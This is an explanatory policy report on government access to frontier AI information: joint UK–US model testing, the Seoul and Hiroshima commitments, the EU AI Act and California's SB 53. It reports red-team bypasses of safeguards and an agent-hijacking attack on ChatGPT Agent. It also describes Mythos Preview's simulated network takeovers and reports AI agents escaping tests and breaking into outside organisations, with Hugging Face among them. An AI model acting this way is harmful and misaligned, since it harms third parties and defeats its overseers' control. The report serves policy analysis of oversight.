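In April 2024, the UK and US institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. The American institute, part of the standards body NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. These covered major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. NIST said the American institute would work closely with its British partner when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

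The institutes jointly tested a version of Claude. They found that it was better than any other model they had tested at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. They then jointly tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes that test. Two people who knew about the test of Gemini Ultra told TIME that it had revealed no significant new risks.

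At the time, the British institute had about ten times the budget of the American one, but most of the developers were in the United States. The arrangement suited both institutes, but it left British access partly dependent on decisions by the American government and American companies. In September 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos 5.1 model out of British pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

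### What the testers found

The clearest example of testers finding flaws that no written report could have contained is from July 2025, when CAISI, the US institute's successor, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers found two security flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. At first they thought OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where that user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

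Before that test, an honest report from OpenAI would have described the defences but not the flaws. To find the flaws, the testers needed expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, and the persistence to return to something they had first dismissed.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. Some concerned the way OpenAI had connected the parts of its product, which let harmful material through unchecked. Testers found those only because they examined the complete product as well as the model. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one attack by government testers, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it.

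But the testers had advantages that criminals lack. They knew how the safeguards worked, could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't risk losing their accounts, since OpenAI had switched off its system for banning users. The number of flaws they found therefore overstates how easily an ordinary attacker would succeed. By the end of the testing, AISI judged OpenAI's safeguards to be substantially stronger. Finding an attack that defeated all of them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

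Almost all of this information comes from the two companies, which chose what to publish and had a strong incentive to describe problems they had already solved. AISI welcomed their accounts but added few details of its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI published more about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes AISI as the only body outside the US with the access needed to judge the model's safety. AISI published its results within a week of the announcement.

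The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any of the institute's expert-level tasks of this kind before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed these tasks 73% of the time.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would take 20 hours to complete the attack.

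| | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Complete takeovers | 3 in 10 attempts | None |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate how reliably the model would succeed. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The result does show that the model could succeed, which no earlier model had done. AISI also expected better results with more than the 100 million tokens it allowed per attempt.

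The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack the equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether well-defended systems were at risk.

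AISI stated the limits of its results carefully, but CEPA told its readers that AISI had warned that Mythos "could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure". That goes well beyond what AISI found. People who hear about such results second-hand, including officials, may not learn of their limits.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so the newer version had almost certainly improved. A report from April would already have been out of date.

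AISI tested Mythos Preview with a set of private tests that it had already run on models from several companies. This let officials see how far ahead the model was without relying on Anthropic's choice of test or comparison. They would have had to rely on that choice if Anthropic had run similar tests itself and described them to the government in writing.

### What the institutes exchange

By November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes had ten members, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. The network's first meeting covered how to measure and reduce AI risks. Members mostly exchange methods and research, which they can do without any developer's permission. The UK, the US and Singapore led the first joint test, which used Meta's Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone could download.

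Individual agreements can go further. The British and American institutes agreed to share access to models, whereas the AI Security Institute's agreement with Australia, announced in May 2026, covers good practice in testing and the exchange of research findings. Countries without their own agreements with developers therefore learn how to test a closed model, but may have to wait for its release before they can test it.

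This is less than the Bletchley summit seemed to offer, since governments there planned to share test results with each other. AISI's public reports share some results, but there is no public list of the confidential results it has passed to other governments, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies made their broadest promise on information at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework and an explanation of how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

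The signatories could leave out of their public documents anything that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They would still share fuller details with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The UK's list of October 2023 had suggested much the same, but companies had not signed it.

METR counted twelve developers with published safety frameworks by the end of 2025, all of them signatories. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had still not published one, well after the deadline.

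The promise about confidential details is much harder to check. Anthropic clearly kept it to some degree, because it gave CAISI, a body of its home government, internal documents and unreleased safeguards. OpenAI gave similar material to AISI, which isn't part of its home government but could count as a trusted actor. OpenAI also let CAISI test its models and gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, but did not mention giving it internal documents. There is no comparable public account for most other signatories. They may have briefed their governments in private or told them nothing. Even telling them nothing might not break the promise, because "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the company. The commitments would have been easier to monitor if each company had said publicly which body it reported to and when, without revealing the contents.

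### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries tried a more public method. In October 2023 they adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of an initiative called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. Everyone answers the same questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. It has seven parts:

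- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- transparency about advanced AI systems
- governance and the handling of incidents
- ways to mark or trace AI-generated content
- research on safety and on AI's effects on society
- work that benefits people more widely

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covered 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI answered, but so did many organisations that don't train frontier models, including several large Japanese technology companies. The analysis found that organisations combined several methods of finding risks, such as deliberately attacking their own systems, but varied in how open they were with the public. Tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside some of the largest companies.

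A common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare than the policies of 2023 did, when each company chose the length of its answers to the UK government. But the companies write their own answers, and the questions are mostly about general practice, so the answers are what the UK government calls model-agnostic. An official could learn from them that a company tests for hacking skill before release, but not that its next model was unexpectedly good at hacking.

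### Warnings between competitors

The agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 is narrower, but it at least covers news of that kind. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be behind them.
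- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

A company may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum names nine, including improving filters, tests, monitoring and incident plans. For example, a company that receives a collection of prompts that defeat a rival's filters can use them to strengthen its own filters, but not to make its product more attractive to customers. This limit reduces the commercial risk of sharing. The Forum also designed its legal arrangements to avoid breaches of competition law.

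In February 2026, after almost a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. Members had also used this information to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have legitimate or harmful uses. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member frontier developers and to set up further channels with governments where necessary.

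The Forum says that sharing has led to real safety improvements, which is quite plausible because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But it hasn't published how many warnings members exchanged or how quickly they arrived, or described a single case in which one prevented harm. Publishing the number of warnings in each category would reveal little to attackers. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether most members use the exchange often or rarely.

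### Promises to notify governments

Some developers have also promised in their own policies to notify governments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, checked whether the largest American developers had made such promises.

| Developer | Promise to notify a government about a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Will notify a relevant US government body if a model needs more than the company's "ASL-2" level of protection |
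| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety |
| OpenAI | None found |
| Meta | None found |
| xAI | None found |

The Future of Life Institute also found no framework at any of the five for reporting serious incidents. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had contacts in government agencies and a 24-hour procedure for reaching them about particular dangers, such as biological ones.

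A company can share information with governments without a written promise, as OpenAI did when it gave British testers some of the deepest access on record. But such access depends on a working relationship, whereas a written promise specifies an event after which the company should inform the government even if relations are poor.

Anthropic's promise was the firmer of the two. The company said it "will" notify, and the trigger was a level of protection that Anthropic itself has to announce internally and put into practice. However, the promise covered only the US government, not the UK's, and it may be out of date because in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained it. Google DeepMind had kept its wording from the previous version of its framework, but it promised only to "aim" to share, and only where this would help safety.

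The word "unmitigated" in Google DeepMind's promise lets the developer decide whether a risk requires notification. Suppose the developer of the invented trillion-parameter model, which turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking, had made the same promise. If it judged that the filters it added had dealt with the risk, it would not have to notify anyone. If those filters were in fact as weak as some that government testers have examined, officials would first hear about the model's hacking ability after its release.

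## Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union has replaced some of these promises with legal duties. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document and report on those models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Most of the reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models.

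The Act has two levels of duties. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm from a highly capable model. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide have models above it.

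### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline is this early because developers allocate computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will reach the threshold, according to Recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

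The hypothetical trillion-parameter model, which takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 105 days to train, would cross the threshold after about 12 days at a steady pace. If the developer had not foreseen this, its notice would be due by day 26. But a developer planning a run of that size would know much earlier, so the notice could well be due before training starts.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It needn't include a forecast of the model's abilities or a case for going ahead, both of which the UK's list of October 2023 suggested. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It could designate the version of the invented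 model that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time and so needs only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The notice is one of five reporting duties:

| What the developer provides | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold | Commission | Within two weeks |
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and results | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
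| Information on what the model can and can't do | Companies that build products on it | When they intend to use the model |
| Summary of the training data | Public | Published for each model |
| Reports of serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Without undue delay |

The first and last duties apply only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source models without systemic risk from the second and third. Officials must keep the information they receive confidential.

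Developers write the public summary of their training data on a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form's categories of data include web pages, private datasets from other companies, user data and AI-generated text. Copyright holders can use the summary to check whether a developer may have trained on their work.

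### The documentation form

The Act leaves many details open. Independent experts filled them in with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form*, on which each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The three often get different versions of the same fact. For the invented model, they would receive:

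| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 × 10¹² | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | About 2 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Training compute | 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Training time | 105 days, or about 2 million chip-days | 3 to 6 months | Nothing |
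| Intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Developers must give business customers their part of the model documentation without being asked. The AI Office must request its part, stating the legal basis and purpose and asking only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The public has no right to any of the documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official *Transparency Chapter*, signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing what they have documented. Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

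The form's biggest omission is test results and known weaknesses, which were central to the original model cards. A hospital building a tool on the model would learn the model's intended uses and the types of data it was trained on, but not how often it makes mistakes. The hospital can request further information it needs to understand the model's limits, and the developer must normally answer within 14 days, but the hospital has to know what to ask for.

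### The Framework and the Model Report

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and is much more demanding. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework covers the company's general procedures, and a Model Report covers a particular model.

In the Framework, the company explains when it tests its models, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards each level of risk requires and who is responsible. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The AI Office can later compare this estimate with what happened to judge how well the company predicts its own models.

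The Model Report includes:

- how the developer built the model, and how it has used it, including to develop or test other models
- why it considers the risks acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion
- all test results that bear on the risks, how testers obtained them and what access and resources they had
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
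- the safeguards and security measures, with the limits of the safeguards
- any available reports from outside testers
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples are useful because they let officials check whether the model really failed or the test was badly designed. With only a score, officials would have to trust the developer's reading of the test. The details about testers also help officials tell whether the testing involved a month of serious effort or only an afternoon.

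The AI Office may get the report too late to influence the release, though. Suppose the developer of the invented model signs the Code, decides on 1 March to train the model, starts on 1 April and releases it on 1 September:

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Last day for notice | Proof that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 12 April | Last day to approve the Framework, if notice came on 15 March | The unredacted Framework, within five business days of approval |
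| Late May | Tests reveal unexpected hacking skill | Possibly nothing |
| 1 September | Release | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 September | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | The full Model Report |

The company must approve its Framework at least two weeks before release. It may delay its Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The interim version must explain why the company went ahead and describe anything about the model that changes the wider risks.

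The AI Office could therefore wait more than three months to hear about the hacking skill. It might hear sooner if the company concluded that the discovery had undermined its Framework, because the company would then have to update the Framework and send the Office the new version. A model that the company uses only internally needs no Model Report until its release.

After release, the company must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model by the company, it must finish updating the report before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

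Signatories also agree to have independent experts test each new model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the Code recommends giving testers at least 20 business days of access before release. That would leave one to two and a half weeks for the expert stage of AISI's three-tier testing, which takes several weeks in the most serious cases.

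### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" gives companies a lot of room. The Code has firmer deadlines for the first report, which depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
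| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cyberattack is much stricter than California's usual 15 days. The Code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances". Kodama and Chen's guide shortens the first category to "serious disruption", which leaves out the word "irreversible". The omission matters because a power cut that engineers can fully repair may not count, however many people it affects.

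The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty. The first report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response and any advice for officials. The company can add the root cause later, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's complaint about short deadlines that assume a company already knows the cause. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It keeps its records for at least five years.

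Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. A near miss may lead a company to update its Framework or Model Report, and data on near misses may appear in a later report about a real incident. If no incident follows and the company sees no need for an update, the AI Office may never hear about the near miss.

### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as several that don't train frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

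Meta refused to sign the Code, though it still has to obey the Act. It argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path", as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported in August 2025.

The European Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, which it says makes enforcement more predictable and reduces paperwork. A company that doesn't sign is expected to explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may get more requests for information and for access to its models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission has clearly made refusing less convenient, but "forcing" is too strong,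 since Meta didn't sign.

### The first requests for information

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission had no power to enforce them. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described how, in May 2026, it still depended on companies to offer access to their models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

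The AI Office used its new powers within the month. It sent its first requests for information, probably on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

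Some requests concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office about complying. The duty to publish had applied for over a year by then. That is a poor record, given that anyone can check compliance online, and it suggests that many companies were waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the rule.

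The companies were probably obliged to answer the requests, although each was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about products built on AI models, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. Requests to model developers rest on a different article of the Act, and Mondaq describes these as requiring companies to produce documents. Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, and dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) also described these as binding.

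### Questions about the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies voluntarily disclosed documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

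On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had asked how many had happened and which had occurred in Europe. She said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She didn't say how many reports the Commission had received.

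Her account is the best public evidence so far on how the incident-reporting duty works, and it is fairly discouraging. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so the duty depends heavily on how well developers monitor their models.

Virkkunen also called outside testing an obligation under the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the Act's text doesn't require it. The Code does, so the Commission can hold OpenAI and Anthropic to it because they signed, but would have a harder case against a company that didn't, such as Meta.

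Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined anyone.

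Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during testing, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A formal case would test the question. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a literal reading, a developer does not have to report incidents involving a model it hasn't released, even if the model breaks into another company's systems.

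There are good arguments against that reading. The Act can require notice of a model before its training ends, which would make little sense if the rules covered only released models. The Code's signatories promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. The exclusion also wouldn't cover a test of a model already on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Still, the Code can't extend the law it interprets, so a court might side with the companies.

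The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026). Until the facilities are ready, it will have to rely mainly on companies' answers and outside testers.

### Burden, vague terms and secrecy

The law firm Latham & Watkins objects in *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code imposes extensive duties and prescribes internal structures that may clash with the ones companies already have. The Commission replies that the Code is voluntary and saves signatories work. It also accepted in its *General FAQ* that companies might need time to implement every measure. Smaller companies can send less detailed Model Reports.

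The documentation form gives little support to the complaint, because its recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words and the developer should already know most of the answers. Model Reports take far more work, but they apply to a handful of very rich companies, which need much of the same analysis to decide whether a release is safe.

Latham & Watkins is more convincing when it says that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. Two honest companies could disagree about whether a break-in was a "serious" breach or whether a change to a model was "material". A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to make companies apply the Code consistently. Published examples of what does and doesn't count as serious or material would probably help more.

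Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. The Code's drafters wrote that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test of this. If the Commission punishes the two companies mainly for what they disclosed, other developers will learn to define "serious" narrowly. They will have more reason to report incidents if it instead punishes poor precautions or late reports and gives credit for candour.

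Critics want developers to publish more of the information the Code covers. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* objects that signatories don't have to publish their model documentation. They must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Commission's answer rests largely on the Act's protection of trade secrets. Business customers can also complain to the Commission if a developer withholds information it must give them.

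Trade secrets are a fair reason to keep a model's design and exact compute confidential, but a poor one for the Commission to withhold how many incident reports it receives, how many arrive on time and how many concern each kind of harm. Those totals would show whether the reporting duty works, and if enough companies report, they needn't identify anyone.

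## Reporting laws in American states, South Korea and China

After Donald Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in January 2025, American states began writing their own reporting laws. California's first attempt had failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers and a way to shut their models down. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires neither. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

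### Whom SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by treating them as separate runs. Biden's proposed rule had left this question open. The invented trillion-parameter model, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would fall below the threshold unless its developer used more than another 10²⁵ operations for later training.

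Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must publish a short report when they release a model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only large ones must publish a safety framework and report on the risks of internal use.

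The act's fines also apply only to large developers. A small company with one very large model would have to report a fatal incident, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Verification will be hard with a threshold based on compute, because outside estimates of compute are so uncertain.

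### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

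The company must then follow its own framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't, whereas the frameworks promised at Seoul were voluntary. But the act sets no minimum standard for the commitments in a framework, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep them vague. For example, a commitment to use outside testers "where appropriate" is hard to break.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at or before a model's release. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders were involved and what else they did to follow the framework. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. The act doesn't require error rates on ordinary tasks.

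Companies may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety if published. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban matters because companies write all of these documents themselves.

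### Confidential summaries of internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models inside the company. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

This is close to the 90-day report that Charnock and colleagues proposed, and it regularly informs officials about models that the public can't yet use. But the duty is only to summarise assessments, and the act sets no standard for how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a company in this position has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all.

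Cal OES must limit access to staff who need to know. The act lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because these summaries are among the most likely sources of national security information, which a state emergency office can do little with on its own.

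### What counts as a critical safety incident

The act defines "catastrophic risk" before it defines an incident. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, storage or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must have done one of three things:

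- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

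A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

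All but the last of California's categories of reportable incident require harm to have already occurred. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to tell the state, whereas under the EU's Code of Practice it would have five days to tell the AI Office.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Officials would have to ask for other details, such as how a model escaped or how long the company took to notice.

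Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal that accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries. The public can also report incidents there, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

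Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk has less protection. Kodama and Chen explain that an older Californian law protects all employees who report suspected lawbreaking, which would include a company's breach of its own framework. That law wouldn't obviously cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule.

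These protections may be the act's best way to check that developers are candid, because an insider can know about an assessment or incident that the developer never reported to the state.

Only the attorney general can seek fines, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that can be fined. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $15 million for the same company, and far more for the largest developers.

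### The first year

The public knows very little about what companies have filed. California's public records law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports. The first official summary, which will give anonymous, combined figures on incidents, isn't due until 1 January 2027. Before the act took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that critics thought it would not give the public full visibility. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

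The hearing was about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Since it had caused no injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, only the clause on deception could have applied. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), left that clause out of its summary of the act.

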